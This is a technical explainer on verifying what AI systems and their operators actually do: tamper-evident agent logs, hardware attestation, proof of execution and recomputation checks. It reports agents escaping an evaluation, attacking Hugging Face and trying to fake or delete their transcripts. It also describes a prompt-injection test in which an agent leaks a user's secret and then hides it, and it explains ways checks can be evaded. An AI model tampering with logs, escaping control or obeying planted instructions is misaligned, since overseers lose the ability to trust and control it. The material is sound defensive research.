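Several designs from 2026 apply these methods to AI agents, which can take thousands of actions in a row and may damage something along the way. The most thoroughly measured is by Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*. For every action, their system records eight things:

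- the action that the model proposed, without the reasoning behind it
- the rules that checked the proposal, and their verdicts
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the documents and earlier results the agent had consulted
- hashes of the agent's program, tools and packages
- any other agent that delegated the task

The difference between the first and the fourth would be useful to the hospital, because a filter may block what the model proposes. The list of hashes doesn't include model weights, so the hospital would have to ask for those too.

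The recorder chains the events, builds a Merkle tree over every hundred of them, and puts each tree's root on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers copy. The blockchain holds only the 32-byte roots and links to earlier roots. The contents of the events stay in an encrypted store, and the operator can give an auditor the keys to three events out of 1,000 without revealing the rest.

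Bindschaedler and colleagues altered a log of 10,000 events at ten positions and ran their verifier on it. The table shows how many of the ten changes the verifier caught.

| Change | Hash chain alone | Chain and tree | Chain, tree and public root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Deleted entry | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Swapped entries | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A second version of the log | 0 | 0 | 10 |

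The chain did not detect a change to the last entry, because there was no later entry to reveal it. These results follow from the mathematics, so they mostly confirm that the program works. They also depend on the verifier having the right material, and detecting that a log has been cut short after a break-in still requires a copy stored elsewhere.

The full system took about 48 microseconds for a typical event and used 512 bytes of storage, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. Closing a batch and signing its root took around 30 milliseconds. Most of the events were synthetic, although the team also replayed 38 from real runs of a programming agent. The team measured the computing work for 100 transactions on a test network and estimated from it that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a network built on top of it.

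Batches of 100 would suit the hospital badly because, at its pace, each batch would take 2.4 hours to fill, and the entries would be unsealed until then. Publishing a root every minute on the cheaper network would cost about $1,200 a year at the same prices. The company could also send each root to the hospital and the regulator at almost no cost. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a public blockchain is only worth paying for when the parties haven't agreed on a witness in advance. A hospital and its supplier have a contract, so they can agree on one.

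Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, proposes a similar recorder for messages between agents, human approvals and tool calls. High-risk events would each get their own entry on a blockchain, and routine ones would share a root. The paper reports no measurements, but it responds to a real incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Brömme cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which found that around 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board. The investigation also documented attempts to fake, edit or delete transcripts. An AI system may therefore tamper with its own log, so the log has to be moved out of the system's reach quickly.

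Brömme also points out that two programs can write the same event with different spacing or field order, so the hashes differ even though nobody has tampered with anything. Both designs therefore put each event into one exact format before hashing it.

Hospitals sometimes have to delete patient data, so their logs need to allow erasure and still reveal tampering. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents are allowed to do, does this by chaining a hash of the content instead of the content itself. The operator can erase an old message and the chain still verifies, and the log records the erasure as a new entry. Like the others, *aiAuthZ* needs an outside copy of the latest hash to detect a rewrite of the whole log by someone with full access.

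### Entries that nobody made

None of this cryptography applies to an event that never entered the log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on the harness, the program that runs an agent and records what it does. They gave one harness a hash chain and then made it write false records. The chain verified in all 28 runs, 14 in which the harness left out a reply from the model and 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never produced.

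A log can also omit events without anyone intending to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls and records neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, this or a similar omission affected 19 of 28 runs. None of the sixteen agent frameworks the team examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

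Comparing a log with a second record reveals alterations more reliably than carefully reading the log alone. When Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records, a panel of human readers noticed 37% of the changes by majority vote. One AI reader noticed 85%, but it also called 42% of the untouched records altered. The team also recorded the traffic between the harness and the model from outside the harness and compared this second record with the log being checked. In one set of runs, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

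*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the second record is necessary. Applied to the hospital, the proof compares two possible days on which the company's log contains the same 997 entries. On the first day the system produced 997 labels. On the second it produced 1,000, and the log omits three of them. The hashes and signatures are identical, so no rule that reads only the log can tell the days apart. A rule that never gives a wrong answer must therefore return "undecidable" for both.

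The hospital can check the log against its own queue, which received every label. If the queue has 1,000 labels and the log has 997, the claim that the company logs everything is false, and even one missing entry would disprove it. Confirming the claim is harder because the hospital has to match every label with an entry and be sure that no label could have bypassed the queue. The hospital may have no second record for an undeclared program that drafts replies to patients.

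An operator who keeps the log, the keys and the only copy of the latest hash can rewrite everything, so the verifier has to trust that operator. *BioFirewall* reports this weakness in its current release, where the same administrator controls the log and the program that verifies it. The software can publish its latest hash elsewhere, but the project runs no outside store. A hospital that is told an operator's logs are tamper-proof should ask who else has the hashes.

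### How long the proof lasts

A patient might sue ten years after a wrong label, and by then the cryptography protecting the log may have failed. In *Joint statement on recent advances in cryptography*, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics. The companies named no algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which are newer algorithms that should also withstand quantum computers.

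The effect on a log depends on whether the weaknesses are in signatures or hash functions. The statement suggests they are in signatures or other public-key methods, because the post-quantum standards replace those. One of the standards builds its signatures entirely from hash functions, so it would be unlikely to survive a serious break in them. The companies haven't confirmed this inference.

If a signature algorithm fails, anyone able to exploit the flaw can sign a false root in the company's name and date it to 2026. The signature on a genuine root then proves little, but the root can still be trusted if the hospital wrote it down at the time or a newspaper printed it. Haber and Stornetta's *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* describes a scheme whose security depends on hash functions and on the published hashes remaining available. A log that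 depends on witnesses therefore stays reliable longer than one that depends on a signature alone.

A broken hash function would be worse, because a forger might be able to produce two different entries with the same hash. Time-stamping the log again with a newer method before the old one fails solves both problems. Bayer and colleagues showed that this preserves the original date. The first stamp must be genuine, because nobody could yet forge it when the second was made.

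The second stamp has to cover the log together with its old certificate. Haber and Stornetta originally proposed renewing only the certificate. The 1992 paper corrects this, because once the old hash function is broken, a different document could match the same certificate. So the hospital must keep the full log, not just the roots. At the Agent Flight Recorder's 512 bytes per event, a year of labels comes to about 187 megabytes, which an ordinary computer can hash in seconds.

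It is hard to know when to renew old records. Anthropic and OpenAI are "not publishing [their] methods or exact discovery timelines", and another laboratory or a government could have found the same flaws earlier. The hospital therefore can't wait for an announcement that its algorithm has failed. A new stamp costs next to nothing, so the hospital might as well renew its old records now, with a post-quantum signature and a published root.

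Much of the industry is moving to post-quantum cryptography. The two companies plan to move their own systems by the first half of 2027. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), six other companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, joined them in supporting a faster switch. The new signatures are larger. One made with the smallest version of ML-DSA, a NIST standard, takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older type. Signing one root a minute would produce about 3.5 megabytes of signatures a day, a negligible amount for the hospital.

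Newer algorithms can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July researchers used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. No production system was using HAWK. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency now advises operators of sensitive government networks to make their algorithms easy to replace.

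A log server's signature algorithm can be replaced with a software update, but replacing one built into a security chip can be much harder. The NSA has warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). A hospital that plans to rely on signed reports from such chips should therefore ask which algorithm they use before signing the contract.

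## How does a machine prove which software and model it runs?

A security chip can sign a report of what a server has loaded, and the company's administrators cannot write that report themselves. But the chip's register is only as accurate as the loading program that sends it hashes. Measured boot reduces this problem by having each program hash the next one before starting it. The loading program then has a hash on record too, so the hospital can check that the server started a version that always hashes the weights.

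### Three programs and one register

The most common security chip is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Its boot registers return to a fixed value when the server restarts. After that, software can change a register only by extending it:

new = H(old || measurement)

Here H is a hash function, || joins two values end to end, and the measurement is the hash of the program about to start. Finding a measurement that would produce a chosen value isn't feasible. The table shows one start of the company's server, again with invented four-character hashes.

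| Program about to start | Program that measures it | Measurement | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (power on) | none | none | 0000 |
| Boot loader | Firmware | 5a10 | c3f2 |
| Operating system kernel | Boot loader | 88e4 | 19bd |
| Model-loading program | Kernel | d07c | 6e55 |

Nobody can tell from 6e55 alone which programs started, so the server also keeps an event log of the three measurements in an ordinary file that an administrator can edit. To check the log, the hospital replays it, which means starting from 0000 and repeating the three calculations with the logged measurements. The result should equal the value the chip signs.

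Suppose someone starts the server on Tuesday with an altered kernel, whose measurement is 41aa. The register now ends at f208. If the log contains 41aa, the replay also gives f208, but 41aa is not on the hospital's list of approved kernels. If someone edits the log to read 88e4, every entry looks approved, but the replay gives 6e55 while the chip signs f208. The hospital can tell from this mismatch that the log is false, though not which kernel is running.

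This is the same method as the hash chain from the company's log server, except that a chip, rather than an outside witness, keeps the newest hash. The chip's registers reset when the server restarts. If the server ran something else overnight and restarted at 07:55, the registers hold no record of it at 08:00. A TPM's signed report also includes a count of restarts, so the hospital can at least ask why the server restarted.

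Nothing measures the firmware code that runs first, so the hospital has to assume that it works as intended. Together with the chip, this code is the root of trust. Measured boot records the programs that start but does not block any of them. Many servers also use secure boot, which only starts programs that have a valid signature.

### One attestation from start to finish

RFC 9334, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023, gives standard names to the parties in remote attestation. It divides the hospital's job as verifier among several roles.

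| Role in RFC 9334 | In the hospital example | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The company's server, with its chip | Evidence: the signed measurements |
| Endorser | The chip's manufacturer | A certificate for the chip's key |
| Reference value provider | The hospital's safety board | The approved measurements |
| Verifier | A small program at the hospital | A verdict on the evidence |
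| Relying party | The patient portal | The decision to send messages or hold them back |

On Tuesday morning, an attestation would go like this:

1. The hospital's program sends the server a nonce.
2. The chip signs the nonce and its register values with a key that never leaves the chip. The server returns this report along with the event log.
3. The hospital's program checks the signature and the certificates behind it, which lead from this chip's key up to the manufacturer.
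4. It confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, then replays the event log.
5. It compares each measurement with the approved values and rejects any firmware version with a known security flaw.
6. If everything passes, the portal starts sending messages.

The certificates matter because anyone can generate a key and sign a list of approved hashes with it. Without certificates, the verifier knows only that some key signed the hash (Gloria Z, 2026, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*).

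The company could still cheat by answering the hospital's challenges from a server running the approved software and model while sending the patients' messages to another server. Attested TLS prevents this by tying the key of the encrypted connection to the signed report. The portal can then verify that its connection ends inside the machine that produced the report.

Something also has to act on the verdict. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the industry body behind the TPM standard, warns that attestation does nothing for security if the results go into a log that nobody checks. In the hospital, the portal has to refuse to send messages to a server that fails attestation.

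That makes false alarms harmful. A routine kernel update changes a measurement just as an attack does, and a portal that stops sending messages leaves patients waiting. The hospital would therefore need to approve new values before the company installs an update. If a check fails, nurses would need to read unsorted messages in the meantime. Operators of large AI clusters have the same problem on a bigger scale. Trusted Computing Group notes that one wrong signal can lead them to reject hardware worth millions.

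The value of an approved hash also depends on how well someone reviewed the software. If nobody has examined the kernel that hashes to 88e4, a match proves that the server runs that kernel but not that the kernel is safe. A hospital is unlikely to review a kernel itself. The Trusted Computing Group suggests that all of a supplier's customers share one audit, or that suppliers publish their programs for anyone to inspect.

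### From the server to the weights

A TPM report covers everything the server measured as it started, which may include the company's own administration tools. Administrators can still use those tools afterwards to read or change what is in memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates a program from those administrators. The version most useful for AI is the confidential virtual machine, a complete operating system and its programs running in memory that the processor encrypts. The host's administrators can switch it off, but they see only encrypted data if they read its memory.

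Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP technologies can both report what they launched. On TDX machines, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, one register holds a measurement of the firmware and others hold measurements of the rest of the boot chain. Customers can extend one more register with their own measurements. That register would be a natural place for a hash of the model's weights.

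Language models mostly run on GPUs, which have their own processors and memory outside the confidential virtual machine. Nvidia's H100 GPU therefore has its own identity key, measured firmware and chain of certificates. The virtual machine checks the GPU's report and then encrypts the traffic between them. This check shows that a genuine GPU is running approved firmware in its confidential mode, but it doesn't identify the model, because the GPU will run any model's weights.

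In the last step, software has to link the virtual machine to the model's weights. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete example called CORDE. CORDE's software image contains the expected hashes of the model's weights, its configuration and its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The processor's measurement covers both the image and the commands that start each program. When the machine starts, a loader downloads the model files and checks them against the hashes. Another program checks the GPU's attestation and confirms that confidential mode is on. The serving software starts only after these checks succeed.

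If the company used this design, the hospital could also get assurance about the weights by comparing one set of measurements. A different model would need a different list of hashes, which would change the image and therefore the measurement. Shiina and colleagues ran a 32-billion-parameter model this way on one H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud.

This is convenient, but the hospital never sees the GPU's report and has to trust that the attested image checked it. Someone therefore has to have read the code that does the checking. Google delegates more of the checking in its Private AI Compute service, where a user's device connects to a front-end server and trust then passes from one attested server to the next.

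A matching hash can also cover less than it seems to. Suppose the hospital hashes the model's numbers in order but leaves out how they are arranged. Six numbers can form a table with two rows or three, and both would have the same hash even though they compute different things. The hash also misses any change made after it is computed. If the loader hashes the 16-bit weights and then compresses them to 4 bits to save memory, the hash matches but the server runs a model that the safety board never tested. Gloria Z warns about both mistakes, which can happen even if nobody breaks the hash function.

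Everything around the weights has to be measured too. Gloria Z reports that when the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private AI system, it found incomplete measurement to be a major source of vulnerabilities. Feature flags, environment variables and start-up arguments can change what a program does. For the hospital, the measured configuration would have to include the system prompt, the temperature and the setting that allows a substitute model at busy times. If that last setting were in an unmeasured file, the company could turn it on without changing any measurement.

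### Two right programs, one wrong log

CORDE's main purpose is to control what leaves the protected machine, which is relevant to the role specification's list of permitted actions. Before the system sends user data to anyone else, it must record the exact content, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can read. If the sorting service worked this way, the log would have an entry for each label sent to the nurses' queue and for any reply to a patient.

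Shiina and colleagues tested this by hiding instructions for an AI agent in a web page. The agent sent the user's secret to an outside address and then answered the original question as though nothing had happened. The log contained the outgoing request, including the secret. Across 723 test tasks, all 13,402 tool requests that an outside server received matched an entry in the log. Recording the requests added 0.44% to the time per task.

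Attestation by measurement alone identifies which program is running but not which copy, so a verifier who cares about a particular copy also has to ask for its key. Without that key, the company could run two copies of the approved log program, write the disclosures to one, and show the hospital the other, and both would pass. CORDE gives each log its own key, and the serving program reports which log it is tied to. Users can then check that they are reading the log in which the system recorded their data.

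The log does not stop a provider from hiding information in an innocent-looking entry. Shiina and colleagues assume that providers will avoid this because the entry would remain as evidence. That assumption seems reasonable for a company with a reputation to protect, but much less reasonable for a government.

### A phone that refuses to connect

The best-known deployed system of this kind is Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with Apple's own chips and a hardened operating system. Apple also promised to publish every production software image and record it in a public, append-only log. Willison (2024) quotes Apple as saying that devices will send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software.

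The phone therefore acts as both verifier and relying party, and its owner doesn't have to do anything. The public log makes it harder to target one person. If Apple wanted to run a special image that copied one user's requests, it would have to list that image in the log, where any researcher could find it. The hospital would benefit from the same arrangement, because a version altered just for the hospital would stand out from the versions the company's other customers use.

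In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two additions that address trust in the hardware. An append-only ledger lists every Google machine in the fleet, which makes it harder to add a tampered one unnoticed. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, name Google's Titan security chip as one hardware root of trust and say that the software beneath the virtual machines is open source. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

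The second root of trust partly addresses an objection in Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), which argued that attestation gave users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owned the attestation keys. A company that controls those keys can, in principle, sign a report for a server that doesn't exist. With two independent vendors, forging a report for the components they protect would require help from both or a breach at both.

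Apple still decides which software its devices accept, and the phone that does the checking also runs Apple's software. Outsiders get a public record of what Apple approved, which is useful mainly if people read it. Apple encourages them to do so with research tools and rewards. Amir (2026) reported in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* that Apple made the payment in August 2026 for a flaw that allowed file writes with the highest privileges. Publishing software helps people find such flaws, but attestation only identifies which program is running, not whether it has flaws.

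### What the server did after the report

Everything so far concerns what a server loaded. Suppose the company's server passes its attestation at 08:00. At 08:10, an intruder uses a flaw in the kernel to overwrite the model's weights in memory. Nothing measures the weights again, so the registers keep their approved values. At 09:00, the hospital sends a new nonce and gets a newly signed report, but it contains the old measurements, which may date from the last restart.

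Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. A company can narrow it by limiting what an intruder can do. Gloria Z recommends images without remote login, package managers or anything else that can change the system while it runs. CORDE mounts its main file system as read-only. Apple restarts its shared inference software frequently so that a successful attack doesn't last long. These measures help, but the hospital still has to infer what the server did from what it loaded.

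The inference can fail even without an intruder, because the router can still send the evening's overflow traffic to the smaller model. The company could also run a second confidential virtual machine on the same server. Neither machine can inspect the other, so an accurate report from one contains no information about the other.

Attestation of declared workloads does not reveal undeclared ones, which is a serious gap for a rival state. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second, in which 1% of the capacity goes to undeclared work. That 1% performs 10^17 operations a second, enough to reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold for training in one proposed treaty, in about 116 days. Every declared workload could pass its attestation throughout that time.

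### A proof for every answer

Attestation supports only the installation claim. For the output claim, the hospital needs evidence about each label, which proof of execution provides. The root of trust signs a statement that a particular program ran from start to finish on a particular input and produced a particular output.

Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, built such a system for a microcontroller, a cheap chip found in devices such as sensors and medical equipment. The chip uses Arm's TrustZone-M, which divides it into a small Secure World for trusted code and keys, and a Normal World for everything else. The whole model could not fit in the Secure World, because it needed 76 kilobytes and the Secure World had 64. Putting it there would also have placed every bug in the inference code inside the most trusted part of the chip.

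VECODI instead runs the model in Normal World memory that the Secure World can lock. At the start of a session, the Secure World compares the hash of the code and model with a value stored in advance, and locks the memory that holds them. When an authorised user asks for a result, it does the following:

1. It checks the user's signature and a counter, which prevents anyone from reusing an old request.
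2. It switches off interrupts, so that no other program can run.
3. It unlocks the memory and runs the code from its approved starting point to the end.
4. It locks the memory again.
5. It signs the code, the model's identifier, the public input, the output and the counter.

This nearly closes the gap between check and use, because other software on the chip cannot change the code or the model in between. If the device resets halfway through, it produces no proof. The code also reads the sensor itself, so malware cannot substitute a false image before it reaches the model. The person checking the proof never needs to see the image, which would help protect privacy if the image showed a patient.

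One classification took an average of 1,161.76 milliseconds with the protection and 1,160.93 without it, a difference of 0.07%. Signing the proof took another 230 milliseconds, about a fifth of the classification time. Kiri and colleagues leave this out of the overhead because a comparable system would have to sign its results too. On a device that currently signs nothing, signing would add a noticeable delay.

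The trusted code shrank from 34,865 lines to 1,523, and it stays the same whatever model the device runs. The smaller size may matter more than the speed, since someone can realistically review 1,523 lines. The team also tried to read the locked memory, overwrite the locked code, replay a request, exceed the permitted number of requests and substitute a different model identifier. Every attempt failed, but the team tested each type of attack only once.

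If the hospital's queue accepted only labels with a valid proof that the approved model produced them, it would reject the labels from the smaller evening model. Neither the company's log nor an attestation at 08:00 could block those labels. The company would then have to leave those messages unsorted or admit that it lacked capacity.

VECODI is still a long way from that, however. A 32-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision takes up about 64 gigabytes, more than 800,000 times as much as the model on the microcontroller. A chip with one core and one job can switch off interrupts for a second, but a server that processes many customers' requests together on several processors can't stop everything else for each one. VECODI also relies on the model's supplier to write correct inference code, and it doesn't cover physical attacks on the chip.

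A server could offer a weaker version today. The attested program would create a signing key inside the TEE, include the public half in its attestation report, and sign each label together with a hash of the patient's message. A model running outside the TEE couldn't produce that signature. The hospital would still have to assume that the program hadn't changed since launch, but the company could no longer bypass the approved system just by redirecting messages.

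### A stopwatch instead of a chip

Many machines have no security chip, and some verifiers don't trust the chip's manufacturer, so researchers developed a method based on timing. The verifier sends a challenge, the machine computes a checksum of its own memory, and the verifier checks that the answer is correct and arrived quickly enough. An altered machine should need extra work to produce the right answer, which makes the answer late.

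In 2004, Seshadri, Perrig and colleagues introduced SWATT, a system for small embedded devices. The challenge determines a pseudorandom sequence of memory addresses, and the device reads each one and mixes its content into the checksum. Because the addresses are unpredictable, the device can't prepare the answer in advance. It needs about n × ln(n) reads to reach nearly all of n bytes. For a memory of 16,384 bytes, that is about 159,000 reads, which leaves roughly a 1 in 16,384 chance that any given byte was missed.

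Suppose someone has altered part of the program but kept a copy of the original bytes elsewhere. To give the correct checksum, the device has to test before every read whether the address is in the altered part and, if so, read the copy instead. If an honest pass through the loop takes 20 clock cycles and the test adds 3, the forged checksum takes 15% longer. That adds 150 milliseconds to a one-second computation, which a verifier can measure even over an ordinary network.

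The same group's Pioneer, from 2005, applied the idea to ordinary computer processors and extended it to program execution. Its checksum covers the checking code itself and the state of the processor. Once the verifier accepts the answer, the checked code hashes the program of interest and starts it with interrupts switched off. Pioneer was meant to provide much the same guarantee as VECODI, but it relied on timing the answer instead of on the Secure World.

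SAGE, which Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues presented in 2023, applies the method to Nvidia's A100 GPU. A GPU does thousands of calculations in parallel, so the checksum has to keep all of it busy. Otherwise, idle parts could do the forger's extra work without adding any time. The timing must also be precise, so SAGE runs the timer in an Intel TEE on the same server. SAGE needs no secret key inside the GPU, but the verifier still has to trust the Intel chip.

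All three systems depend on assumptions that are hard to guarantee in someone else's data centre. The verifier has to know exactly which chip is answering and how fast it runs, because a company that secretly uses a chip 20% faster can hide the 15% delay. The verifier also has to rule out the company forwarding the challenge to another, unaltered machine. Finally, there must be no faster way for an attacker to compute the checksum. The designers optimise their code carefully, but this assumption rests on a judgement about the skill of future attackers, not on a mathematical problem believed to be hard, as hash functions and signatures do.

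Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues attacked the method on embedded devices in 2009. In one attack, malicious code moved into memory that the checksum didn't cover, waited for the check to finish and moved back. In another, they compressed the legitimate program to make room for the malicious one, and decompressed it when the checksum needed it. Perrig and van Doorn disputed the paper's claims about their designs. But the first attack is a problem for any check of memory at a single moment, since the memory can change right after the check.

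Timing may work better for checking only whether a GPU has the approved weights in its memory. Gloria Z suggests asking the GPU for a quick calculation that uses the weights, which it can't finish in time if it has to fetch them first. Suppose the approved model takes up 15 gigabytes, and the GPU reads its own memory at 3,000 gigabytes a second but receives data from the rest of the server at 60. Reading all the weights takes 5 milliseconds if they are already in the GPU's memory and 250 if they aren't. This 50-fold difference is a much wider margin than SWATT's 15%.

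The company could still pass this test and use the wrong model. A GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold both the approved model, which would answer the challenges, and a cheaper one, which would label the patients' messages.

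## Can a model's output be checked by recomputing it?

The hospital can test for such a swap without inspecting the machine, by rerunning the approved model on last night's messages and comparing the new labels with the originals. This recomputation check would show whether the approved model produced the original labels if a model always gave the same answer to the same message, but models often give different answers.

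### Why the answers vary

Most services choose words partly at random. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each position it gives every possible token a number called a logit. The serving software turns the logits into probabilities and uses a random number generator to draw a token. Two generators that start from the same number, called the seed, make the same draws. At temperature 0, which the hospital uses, the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest logit.

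Rounding causes variation even at temperature 0. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums into parts, and the split can depend on how many requests it is handling. The same message may therefore produce slightly different logits when the GPU is busy than when it is quiet.

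These tiny differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test by He and Thinking Machines Lab, who ran one prompt 1,000 times through the model Qwen3-235B without random sampling and got 80 different outputs.

Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab also showed that specially written GPU code can remove much of this variation on fixed hardware. The hospital would then only need to check that the labels are identical. But it would need the same type of GPU and the same software as the company, and the company would have to adopt the special code.

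### How far off is each token?

Token-DiFR, the method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, tolerates small differences by measuring how far off each token is. It works like this:

1. The company records the prompt, the output and the seed.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the company's output through the approved model in a single pass, which gives the logits at every position. This is often three to five times faster than generating the text, because the model can process all the tokens in parallel.
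3. The verifier uses the seed to recreate the random noise that the company's software should have used, and adds it to the logits. The token with the highest sum is the one the company should have chosen.
4. The score is the highest sum minus the sum for the token that the company reported.

Each token i has the sum zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ, where ℓᵢ is its logit, T is the temperature and gᵢ is the noise. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution so that each token has the highest sum exactly as often as the model's probabilities require. The serving program vLLM already samples this way, so many companies wouldn't have to change their software.

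Suppose the hospital used temperature 1 and the model had only three tokens to choose from. The numbers here are invented.

| Token | Logit | Noise from the seed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| emergency | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| same day | 3.0 | −0.3 | 2.7 |
| routine | 2.5 | 0.3 | 2.8 |

The verifier expects "routine". If the company reported "routine", the score is 0. If it reported "same day", the score is 2.8 − 2.7 = 0.1, which a little rounding on the company's GPU could explain. If it reported "emergency", the score is 1.6, which is much harder to explain by rounding. At temperature 0 there is no sampling noise, so the verifier doesn't need a seed and would expect "same day".

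A single large score proves little, because machines correctly running the approved model occasionally produce one. The verifier therefore runs the approved model on machines it trusts, averages the scores over batches of tokens, and sets a threshold that these averages rarely exceed. If 99% of these batches, at 300 tokens each, averaged below 0.01, the verifier could set the threshold there, and a company whose batches averaged 0.04 would fail. Karvonen and colleagues measured an average of about 0.04 for a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its weights compressed to 4 bits.

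Averaging works well for detecting a fault that affects every answer, but it can miss a single falsified label. A score of 1.6 in an otherwise perfect batch of 300 raises the average by only 0.005, so the batch would still pass. The hospital should also have someone look at the largest individual scores, especially where the company's label was less urgent than the recomputed one.

### What Token-DiFR can detect

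When the company and the verifier use the same seed, over 98% of tokens match exactly. Karvonen and colleagues tested three models on 2,000 prompts and measured detection by AUC, the chance that a batch from a faulty setup scores higher than one from a correct setup. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means perfect detection.

With 300 tokens, the AUC for detecting 4-bit compression was above 0.999, but this figure covers all thresholds, including some that would raise many false alarms. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the AUC for only those thresholds with a false alarm rate below 1% was 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.000 at 1,000. Smaller changes take more tokens to detect, typically 1,000 to 5,000 when the model's working memory is stored at 8 bits instead of 16.

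The hospital collects about a thousand labels a day, but it would probably need more than these figures suggest, because a compressed model choosing among three labels would usually choose the same one as the original. The test prompts produced long answers with many points where the model found two or more words almost equally likely, and a small change in the model shows up at those points.

The results for Qwen3-30B-A3B are also weaker when the verifier has to accept several types of GPU as honest, though this made almost no difference for the two smaller models. The variation between Nvidia's A100 and H200 GPUs hid a change of temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, even with 10,000 tokens. Detection recovered when both sides used the same GPU type and software, so it would help for the hospital to include both in the role specification.

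A shared seed also limits how much data someone can hide in the output. An intruder on a server could smuggle out a secret model's weights by choosing between plausible words according to a code. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, used the same check to cut the data an intruder could hide to less than 0.5%. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take over 200 days instead of about one. The hospital's labels can carry even less, since a choice among three labels holds at most 1.6 bits.

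### Fingerprints from inside the model

Comparing tokens is a coarse check, because two quite different computations can produce the same token. Activations, the numbers passed between a model's layers, reveal much more about the computation. The company can save a compact fingerprint of them while the model runs, and the verifier can compare it with a fingerprint from its own rerun.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) saves the 128 largest activations from the last layer once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest because rounding disturbs large values less than small ones. It stores them as the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, which takes 258 bytes, instead of storing the values and their positions separately.

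The method distinguished honest from altered runs with 100% accuracy. In one test, the researchers added a short hidden instruction to praise tacos, and at least 67 of the 128 activations differed in rough size from the verifier's. Honest runs on different GPUs and software never had more than 28 such mismatches.

Karvonen and colleagues, however, found that TOPLOC's fixed threshold misses compressed models. This does not contradict the perfect score, which came from tests with different models, different prompts, and 16-bit arithmetic in place of 32-bit. The hospital approved a 16-bit model, so it would worry about a switch to 8 or 4 bits. Ong and colleagues report only a small margin for 8 bits. The fingerprints do contain enough information to detect 4-bit compression, since Karvonen and colleagues detected it from a few tokens when they replaced the fixed threshold with a classifier trained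 on TOPLOC's data.

Activation-DiFR creates a fingerprint by multiplying the activations by a random matrix that both sides know. This shrinks thousands of numbers to a handful while roughly preserving the distance between any two sets of activations. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

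Neither fingerprint shows that the approved model wrote the text. A company could have a cheap model write an answer, then run the approved model over the finished text once and save the fingerprint. The fingerprint would be genuine, but it would show only that the approved model had read the answer. Since reading is faster than writing, the company could still save money on long answers.

The trick would save almost no computation on the hospital's labels, because the approved model must process the whole message to produce the fingerprint, and by then it has done nearly all the work of choosing a label. Someone who wanted to falsify labels for another reason could still use the trick, so the hospital should also check the token scores.

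### A proof in place of a rerun

Token-DiFR and the fingerprints require the verifier to have the weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it used the right model without revealing the weights. The company first publishes a commitment, which, like a hash, ties it to one set of weights. For each answer, it then computes a proof that the committed weights produce that output from the given input. Checking the proof takes the verifier far less computation than rerunning the model.

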